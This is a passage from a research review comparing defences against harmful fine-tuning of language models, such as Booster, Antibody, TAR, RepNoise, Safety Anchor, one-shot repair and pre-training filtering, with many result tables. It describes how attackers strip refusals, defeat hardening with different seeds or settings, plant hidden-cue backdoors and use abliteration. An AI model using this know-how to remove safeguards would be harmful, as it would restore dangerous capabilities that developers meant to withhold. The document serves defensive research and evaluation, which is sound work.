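L_safe(θ) + λ R(θ)

Suppose the simulated step lowers the harmful loss from 4.0 to 3.2. The penalty R is then 0.8. If training flattens the loss around the current weights so that the same step lowers it only to 3.9, the penalty is 0.1, and a real attacker would also make slow progress at first. Meanwhile, the safety loss, L_safe, keeps the harmful loss high by rewarding refusals.

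Antibody, the 2026 method of Nguyen and colleagues, uses the same penalty but adjusts its strength at every step and adds a third term:

L_safe(θ) + λₜ R(θ) + λ_r L_refusal(θ′)

λₜ = max[0, (aₜ − ∇R · ∇L_safe) / ‖∇R‖²]

The value aₜ, recalculated at each step t from the size of ∇R, sets how fast R must fall. If the safety gradient already lowers R fast enough, λₜ is zero. The last term trains the model to give a generic refusal even at θ′, the weights after the simulated harmful step.

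Both methods need a safe answer and a harmful answer to every harmful request in the set. Nguyen and colleagues used 4,972 requests and then tried fewer. The table gives the average share of Llama 2 7B's answers that were harmful after LoRA fine-tuning on film reviews, news articles or maths problems, when a fifth of each dataset was harmful.

| Safe answers | Harmful answers | Booster | Antibody |
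|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 39.3% | 6.4% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 25.0% | 3.5% |
| 4,972 | 4,972 | 13.1% | 1.3% |

With ordinary safety training on all 4,972 safe answers, the average was 31.6%. Booster therefore needed thousands of examples of each kind to help much. Chen and colleagues used 2,000 safety examples, which may partly explain why they found Booster no better than ordinary safety training, with 34.8% harmful answers. They also used full-parameter fine-tuning, which may be a harder test.

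Antibody's low figures don't carry over to open-weight models, because they depend partly on weighting the customer's examples during fine-tuning, and someone who downloads the model can leave that step out. For each example, Antibody compares the probability of the given answer with that of a generic refusal, and gives the example less weight if the refusal is more likely. In the maths test, the flattening penalty alone cut harmful answers from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the weighting brought the figure to 4.4%, and adding the refusal term brought it to 1.2%. The hardening stage took 5.8 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training, but a provider has to run it only once.

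### Simulated attacks and scrambled representations

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (short for tampering attack resistance), simulates attacks of several steps. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, runs simulated fine-tuning attacks on it, and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked versions stay safe:

minimise λ_TR · (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over attacks) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

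L_retain(θ) = average of [ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖² ] over harmless texts x

L_TR measures how unsafe the model is after an attack. L_LM is the ordinary text-prediction loss, and the last term preserves the model's skills by keeping its internal states h close to those of the starting model. Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the attacked model would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed change to the weights. This lets it compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

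Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when the tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, maximised entropy, making the model's predictions on dangerous text as uncertain as possible, than when it raised the attacker's loss. A model trained to raise the attacker's loss learned to make it spike for only the first few steps, and the attacker quickly recovered. Maximising entropy eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

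TAR is mainly used to keep a model from regaining knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A second version protects refusals, but Qi and colleagues note that its reported benefit was marginal.

*Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer. This is meant to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would otherwise bring back. In the paper's tests, the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

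### How the claims held up

Qi and colleagues tested the released RepNoise and TAR models using only the kinds of attack that the two defences were meant to resist. For RepNoise, they reused the original code, data and settings but shuffled the training examples, which the original code had not done. They ran the attack five times with different random seeds, and some of the resulting orders broke the defence. TAR also failed under some seeds. Changing the training software, slightly altering the attack's settings or rewording the test's prompt template could also make the defences much less effective.

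The RepNoise paper had already reported some of this fragility. Its appendix describes an attack with a higher learning rate that raised harmfulness to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defence withstood three epochs of one attack with one random seed but failed within one epoch with another. The main results come from a single standard seed.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that results from a single random seed can be misleading. It compares RepNoise with BECON, a newer defence, under two attack settings. The table gives the harmful score after each attack, where lower is safer.

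| Random seed | RepNoise, setting A | BECON, setting A | RepNoise, setting B | BECON, setting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| Second | 44.4 | 24.6 | 46.2 | 33.1 |
| Third | 36.9 | 24.6 | 42.2 | 32.9 |

A researcher who ran only the first seed would have concluded that RepNoise was clearly better. An attacker can try several seeds and keep the most harmful model, so a defence's worst result matters more than its average.

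The claims for TAR have become more modest. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that it resists 28 attacks for up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, whereas the claim in the current version of the TAR paper is that it resists 26 attacks for hundreds of steps.

Overlapping data may also have inflated some early results. Nguyen and colleagues, following Qi and colleagues, point out that in tests of RepNoise and Booster, the datasets for safety training, the attack and the final test shared examples. Nguyen and colleagues built separate datasets for their own experiments.

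In the broadest comparison, a 2026 benchmark, Hossain and colleagues searched 40 combinations of settings for each attack and scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. Among defended versions of Llama 3 8B released by the defences' developers, TAR did best against the worst attack, lowering the score by 0.12. But the TAR model got only about 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Some of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

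They also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. On the two instruction-tuned models, Booster and three other defences left the average score across malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score. TAR lowered this average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A memory-saving version of Vaccine badly damaged the Llama models' abilities, yet attacks still made them harmful.

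The defences did better against a weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings for this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Under a full-strength attack, every tuned version they tried scored at least 0.82. Hardening might therefore help a user who accidentally trains on a few bad examples, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

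These results fit a pattern described in a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite. Papers often report that defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

A model can relearn to comply with harmful requests from a handful of examples, but it needs much more text to learn a scientific subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text on biology relevant to biological weapons.

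Their filter first searched every document for terms on a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strictest version removed every pre-training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to restore harmless documents to the data for the final phase of training. The classifier needed 198,184 documents, some labelled by experts and some by a language model. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

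O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology section, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and showed no visible loss of other abilities. They were more than ten times as resistant as models given the best defences applied after pre-training. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful text. They chose it because it was the most tamper-resistant method in tests by Che and colleagues (2025). They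 left out TAR partly because, in the same tests, it had struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated skills. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at around $200. The data would be a greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think a good attack dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. That obstacle would be much smaller if someone published such a dataset.

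Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found by a search tool. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the passage this way, but no combination of defences worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given a passage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach models false facts about the subject, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' test scores.

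Filtering training data doesn't preserve refusals either. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data from which toxic and harmful text had been removed, and found them no more consistently resistant to fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as compliance, which require no special knowledge. This seems plausible, and it means that filtering can still limit what a model knows after its refusals are gone.

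The experiment also used fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology test, and they did not instruction-tune the models. A stronger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from related subjects.

### Testing before release

No safeguard built into a model's weights is reliable, so a developer can also test how dangerous its model would be with the safeguards removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers did this thoroughly, and noted that Meta generally didn't publish numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

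A month later, OpenAI researchers published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which evaluates the risk from harmful fine-tuning of the company's gpt-oss models. In a worst-case test, the developer retrains the model as an attacker would and examines what it can then do. The test doesn't make the model harder to retrain, but it can show whether losing its refusals would matter much. It is sensible to assume that gpt-oss can lose its refusals, because another team later removed most of the smaller model's refusals by training it on a single request.

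Such tests need repeating for each new model. Most of the evidence on hardening comes from models with fewer than ten billion weights, and the forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with size. A larger model might take more steps to retrain, and each step would require more computation, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

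## The defences compared when safety examples are scarce

Some defences need no labelled safety data, while Antibody's main tests used nearly 5,000 safe answers and as many harmful ones. The table gives the smallest number of safety examples that worked well if researchers tried several, and otherwise the number they used. The percentages are extra training time, and the GPU hours come from one test on database queries.

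| Defence | Safety examples | Harmful answers too? | Access required | Added cost | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with small steps | 0 | No | Training settings | None | Firm |
| Constrained first tokens | 0 | No | Training program, original model | 0.25 GPU hours | Firm, provider |
| Safe LoRA | 0 | No | Finished update, aligned and unaligned weights | No further training | Provider |
| Safety Anchor | 1 to 8 requests without answers | No | Training program, original model | 7% with 8 requests | Firm, provider |
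| One-shot repair | 1 (10 through OpenAI) | No | Further training of the finished model | 0.02 GPU hours | Firm, provider |
| SafeGrad | 10 to 20 | No | Training program, original model | 54% to 138% | Provider |
| BackdoorAlign | 11 | No | Training data, system prompt | 0.21 GPU hours, 150 tokens per conversation | Provider |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 100 | No | Training program | One extra weight per example to update | Provider |
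| Ordinary mixing | 300 against 100 harmful examples | No | Training data | 3% | Firm, provider |
| SPARD | 3% of the customer's data, from a larger pool | No | Training program | 8% | Provider |
| Chance-constrained training | 5,000 | No | Training program | About 100% | Provider |
| Vaccine | 5,000 | No | Earlier safety training | Doubles safety training | Provider |
| Antibody | About 5,000 | Yes, as many | Earlier safety training, training program | 5.8 hours of safety training instead of 1 | Provider |
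| Filtering pre-training data | 0, but up to 198,184 labelled documents | No | Pre-training data | Under 1% of training | Developer |

The defences that work with about ten safety examples all rely on refusals the model has already learned. They preserve or restore behaviour that the developer probably used far more data to train, so they would do little for a model that never refused reliably.

### A comparison on harmless data

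Zhang and colleagues compared their one-shot repair with seven other defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they fine-tuned to write database queries. Of the two defences not yet described in this report, DirectionAlign resets part of the fine-tuned weights to their values in the aligned model, and STAR-DSS uses a safety signal to adjust training token by token. The query score measures word overlap between the model's query and the correct one.

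| Defence | Attack success rate | Query score | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 14.9 | – |
| None | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Vaccine | 14.6% | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| Antidote | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.9% | 91.5 | 0.21 |
| Constrained first tokens | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| DirectionAlign | 2.1% | 96.8 | 1.33 |
| STAR-DSS | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
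| One-shot repair | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

One-shot repair and STAR-DSS were equally safe and differed mainly in time. One-shot repair took a minute or two, while STAR-DSS took nearly two and a half hours. The gap of 0.8 percentage points between Vaccine and no defence could easily be due to chance. The constrained loss performed almost exactly as its designers had reported for this model and task (3.2%), which is encouraging for a method that needs no safety examples.

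This comparison covers only harmless data and a single task. Zhang and colleagues also tested their repair after harmful fine-tuning, but they didn't test the seven other defences in that setting. This is a serious gap for BackdoorAlign, which was designed to counter harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues repeated a small part of the comparison on GPT-4.1, where the attack success rate was 12.4% with no defence, 3.9% with BackdoorAlign and 0.0% after repair with ten examples. The results also don't show how the defences would rank if each had the same number of safety examples.

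### A comparison with half the data harmful

Entesari and Fazlyab set a much harder test. They first aligned three models on 5,000 safety pairs, then fine-tuned them for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. A classifier judged the answers to 700 harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers it labelled harmful after fine-tuning on film reviews and on maths, and the accuracy on maths. Each result for a defence is the average of three runs.

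| Defence | Qwen 3.5 4B, reviews | Qwen 3.5 9B, reviews | Llama 3.1 8B, reviews | Qwen 4B, maths | Qwen 4B, maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 43.4% | 55.3% | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| Aligned model | 35.0% | 54.6% | 78.6% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| None | 54.6% | 67.0% | 91.0% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Vaccine | 68.8% | 60.1% | 85.1% | 69.7% | 37.8% |
| Booster | 66.5% | 62.8% | 89.4% | 71.5% | 42.7% |
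| SaLoRA | 54.0% | 67.7% | 91.0% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| Lisa | 48.9% | 61.2% | 88.7% | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 60.4% | 83.1% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 37.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.3% | 53.1% | 79.4% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| Chance-constrained | 34.0% | 53.9% | 77.6% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

On the 4B model, Vaccine and Booster did worse than no defence. On the 9B model they did better on film reviews, but on maths, 68.7% of answers were harmful with Vaccine and 68.1% without a defence. A provider therefore can't assume that a defence that helps one model will help another from the same family.

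Safe LoRA and AsFT were among the best defences at limiting harm, but they did this largely by preventing the model from learning. With either defence, the 4B model was worse at maths after fine-tuning on maths problems than before.

The other defences traded safety against learning. Compared with the aligned model, undefended training raised maths accuracy by 46.3 percentage points and the rate of harmful answers by 28.7 points. SafeGrad kept 80% of the accuracy gain and prevented about half of the increase in harmful answers. The chance-constrained method prevented 97% of that increase but kept only 21% of the accuracy gain.

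### How the share of harmful data changes the ranking

A provider would normally expect a poison ratio far below half. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried lower ratios on Qwen 3.5 4B, and Lu and colleagues did the same on Llama 3.1 8B. Both teams trained on 1,000 examples of film reviews and harmful data for 20 epochs at the same learning rate. The table shows the share of harmful answers at each poison ratio.

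| Defence | Qwen, 5% | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 50% | Llama, 5% | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 43.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 67.8% | 74.3% |
| Vaccine | 57.5% | 60.4% | 68.8% | 58.7% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Booster | 46.4% | 49.3% | 66.5% | 59.4% | 59.8% | 67.3% |
| Lisa | 39.5% | 42.1% | 48.9% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 60.6% |
| SafeGrad | 37.7% | 39.3% | 44.5% | – | – | – |
| Safe LoRA | 35.1% | 36.1% | 36.3% | – | – | – |
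| Chance-constrained | 31.1% | 32.5% | 34.0% | – | – | – |
| Constrained first tokens | – | – | – | 21.5% | 25.9% | 33.3% |
| Safety Anchor | – | – | – | 4.1% | 5.8% | 7.3% |

Vaccine did worse than no defence on Qwen and better on Llama at every ratio of harmful data. The attack on Qwen was quite weak at low ratios. With 5% harmful data and no defence, the model gave about as many harmful answers as the original Qwen, so the attack had only cancelled the extra safety training.

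The poison ratio can also change which defence a provider should prefer. On maths with 5% harmful data, SafeGrad gave 41.5% harmful answers and 62.3% accuracy, while the chance-constrained method gave 38.6% harmful answers and 39.5% accuracy. Reducing harmful answers by three points doesn't seem worth losing 23 points of accuracy. With 50% harmful data, the gap in harmful answers was more than 13 points, which makes the choice much harder.

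### Why the rankings disagree

In each of these comparisons, the researchers' own method came first or close to it. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers know how to get the best results from their own method and usually take the settings for rival methods from papers that used other models. Entesari and Fazlyab say they used published settings for the rival methods wherever possible.

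The tests also measure very different things. Zhang and colleagues found that the original Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled 1.5% of harmful requests, while Entesari and Fazlyab counted 55.3% of the same model's answers as harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab used different requests and counted an answer as harmful if a classifier gave it a probability of harm above 0.4 in any of several categories. Because the results differ this much before any fine-tuning, the two studies' rates can't be compared.

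Training on the 5,000 safety pairs raised Llama's harmfulness from 55.3% to 78.6% and also made the 9B Qwen more harmful. The pairs came from BeaverTails, where an answer can count as safe without being a refusal, and the learning rate was 50 times that of the later fine-tuning. Either could have weakened Llama's existing refusals. The chance-constrained method then preserved this unsafe starting point, leaving Llama at 77.6%.

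Vaccine and Booster also had 20 epochs of safety training, while the defences that act during fine-tuning started from a model that had three epochs. The results don't include harm scores for the Vaccine and Booster models before the attack, so their poor performance on the 4B model could come from the longer safety training, the attack or both.

In a third comparison, which defence was safer depended on the model. Chen and colleagues tested SPARD against Lisa and SafeGrad on maths data with added harmful examples. On Qwen 2.5 7B, attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time with Lisa and 30.2% with SafeGrad, but Lisa's maths accuracy was 78.5%, barely above the original model's 77.7%, while SafeGrad reached 85.7%. On Llama 3.2 3B, attacks succeeded 24.2% of the time with Lisa and 71.8% with SafeGrad. The order reversed in a test of full-parameter training on SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights,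 where attacks succeeded 69.0% of the time with Lisa and 23.2% with SafeGrad. SPARD beat both each time, but its own designers ran the tests.

### The missing neutral test

No one seems to have published a neutral comparison of these defences at 1, 10, 50 and 100 safety examples. The evidence comes from separate papers in which researchers tested their own method with different numbers of examples.

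*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a neutral comparison. This survey tested attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning under one protocol. Defences designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. How well they worked also depended on the model's architecture and how far its developer had aligned it, which fits the contradictory results for Vaccine, Lisa and SafeGrad. But the survey's main findings don't address how much safety data a defence needs.

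A fair test would give every defence the same safety examples, use one model, one attack and one judge, and be repeated with several random draws of the examples. Any examples used to choose a defence's settings would count towards its total. For one-shot repair, that total would include the 256 candidates from which Zhang and colleagues picked their refusal, unless a refusal chosen at random was shown to work as well. Much of the software already exists. The benchmark that Hossain and colleagues released can run a fine-tuning attack and score any saved model with a standard judge.

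### A firm with 200 harmless examples

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune an open-weight model on 200 harmless examples of its own and has ten safety examples. The main danger is its choice of training settings. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples did far less damage with LoRA than with full-parameter training, so LoRA at a moderate learning rate is the obvious starting point, and it uses none of the ten safety examples.

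The firm should then compare the model's refusals before and after training. It shouldn't use its ten safety examples for this, because even if all ten answers were safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. Public test sets contain hundreds of harmful requests, along with harmless ones that check for over-refusal.

If refusals have weakened, the ten examples are probably most useful for repair. After harmless training on dialogue summaries, Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 30.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Repairing the model with one refusal example lowered the rate to 0.0% and left the summary score at 71.3. For Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 45.2% to 18.5%, below the original model's 23.6%, again without hurting task performance. The firm should choose general, unambiguous refusals, since refusals about a single topic worked less reliably. It should then repeat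 both safety tests and its own task test. If the first test shows no damage, the firm has no reason to risk over-refusal by repairing the model.

Mixing the ten examples into the training data is a weaker choice because they cover few topics, however large their share. They would make up about 5% of the mixture. SPARD did best when safety data were 3% to 5% of the total, but its dataset was much larger. If the firm can change the training program, the constrained loss and Safety Anchor are better additions, and Safety Anchor could use the requests from the ten examples. No published results support Vaccine, Booster or the chance-constrained method at this scale.

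### A provider that receives unknown data

A provider must assume that some uploads are malicious, but it can collect safety data once and reuse it for every customer. It also controls the training program and the finished model, so it can use several defences in sequence.

A content filter is an easy first step that catches careless attackers. To protect the training itself, Safety Anchor has the best results given how little data it needs. Lu and colleagues also tested it against a hidden-cue attack. With the cue present, 65.7% of answers were harmful without a defence, 31.4% with Lisa, 16.9% with the constrained loss and 4.7% with Safety Anchor. Vaccine (67.2%) and Booster (63.2%) barely changed the rate. Lu and colleagues designed Safety Anchor themselves, so a provider should repeat the test before relying on these results.

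Repair after training is the best-supported step, because it worked almost equally well after 100 and 1,000 harmful examples. An attacker can read the published repair example and prepare for it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding its question to the harmful data with a harmful answer. The repair still brought Llama 3.1 8B from 95.8% to 0.0% and Qwen 2.5 7B from 100% to 10.3%. It took no more than ten epochs on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, so larger models don't seem to need longer repairs.

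The provider should probably repair every model, including those that pass the safety test, because a model with a hidden cue can also pass. The check for over-refusal then matters more, since many of the repaired models will already have been safe.

It is less clear how well defences combine. Nguyen and colleagues designed Antibody to act before and during fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab kept Antibody's first stage and replaced the second with their own method, again using data that was half harmful.

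| Model and task | Antibody, harmful answers | Combination, harmful answers | Antibody, accuracy | Combination, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B, maths | 51.9% | 34.7% | 38.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, maths | 49.2% | 34.1% | 51.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 72.1% | 54.3% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, reviews | 27.3% | 37.8% | 86.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reviews | 33.0% | 44.4% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
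| Llama 3.1 8B, reviews | 47.0% | 63.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The combination was safer on maths and less safe on film reviews, on all three models. Adding or swapping a defence can therefore make a model less safe, and Li and colleagues list combining defences across stages as an open problem. Safety Anchor followed by repair is a sensible pair because both need little data and they act at different times, but apparently no one has published a test of the two together. A provider using both would have to test the whole sequence by attacking it at the highest learning rate and number of epochs that customers can choose. None of these comparisons measured emergent misalignment.

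### A developer releasing weights

More safety examples can't solve the problem for a developer that publishes a model's weights. An attacker can train for as long as they like, and the developer must commit to a defence before knowing how long that will be.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested defences against an attacker who keeps fine-tuning for longer. They applied six hardening defences, including Vaccine and Booster, to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. All 72 defended models ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. This is better evidence than most because Zloczower and colleagues weren't promoting a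 defence of their own.

Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, which gives extra training to the refusals a model forgets most easily, was the one clear exception. It kept harmfulness low throughout the attack in Zephyr 7B but not in the other three models, so a developer could try it but couldn't rely on it.

Two of the six defences, CTRAP and SDD, let the attacker make the model harmful but try to ruin its general abilities in the process, which Zloczower and colleagues call self-destruction. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. In several runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost ability, which would frustrate an attacker who wants a competent assistant. But a well-meaning user whose data contain some harmful examples might also end up with a broken model.

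Even short attacks can defeat hardening. *INSEP* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B, every defence it tested was within 0.07 of the undefended model on its harm measure. The paper proposes a defence against abliteration, in which an attacker removes the internal direction that refusals depend on. Developers also have to expect this attack, which requires no harmful fine-tuning.

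The evidence therefore supports filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data, then running a worst-case test before release, in which the developer attacks its own model to see whether an attacker could still recover that knowledge. If the model retrained in this test is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model through a hosted service, where the provider's defences apply. Hardening is at best an optional extra that may protect users from a few bad examples in their own data. For those users, the developer could also publish a tested repair example and safe default settings, which would take almost no effort and work for anyone who wants the model to stay safe.
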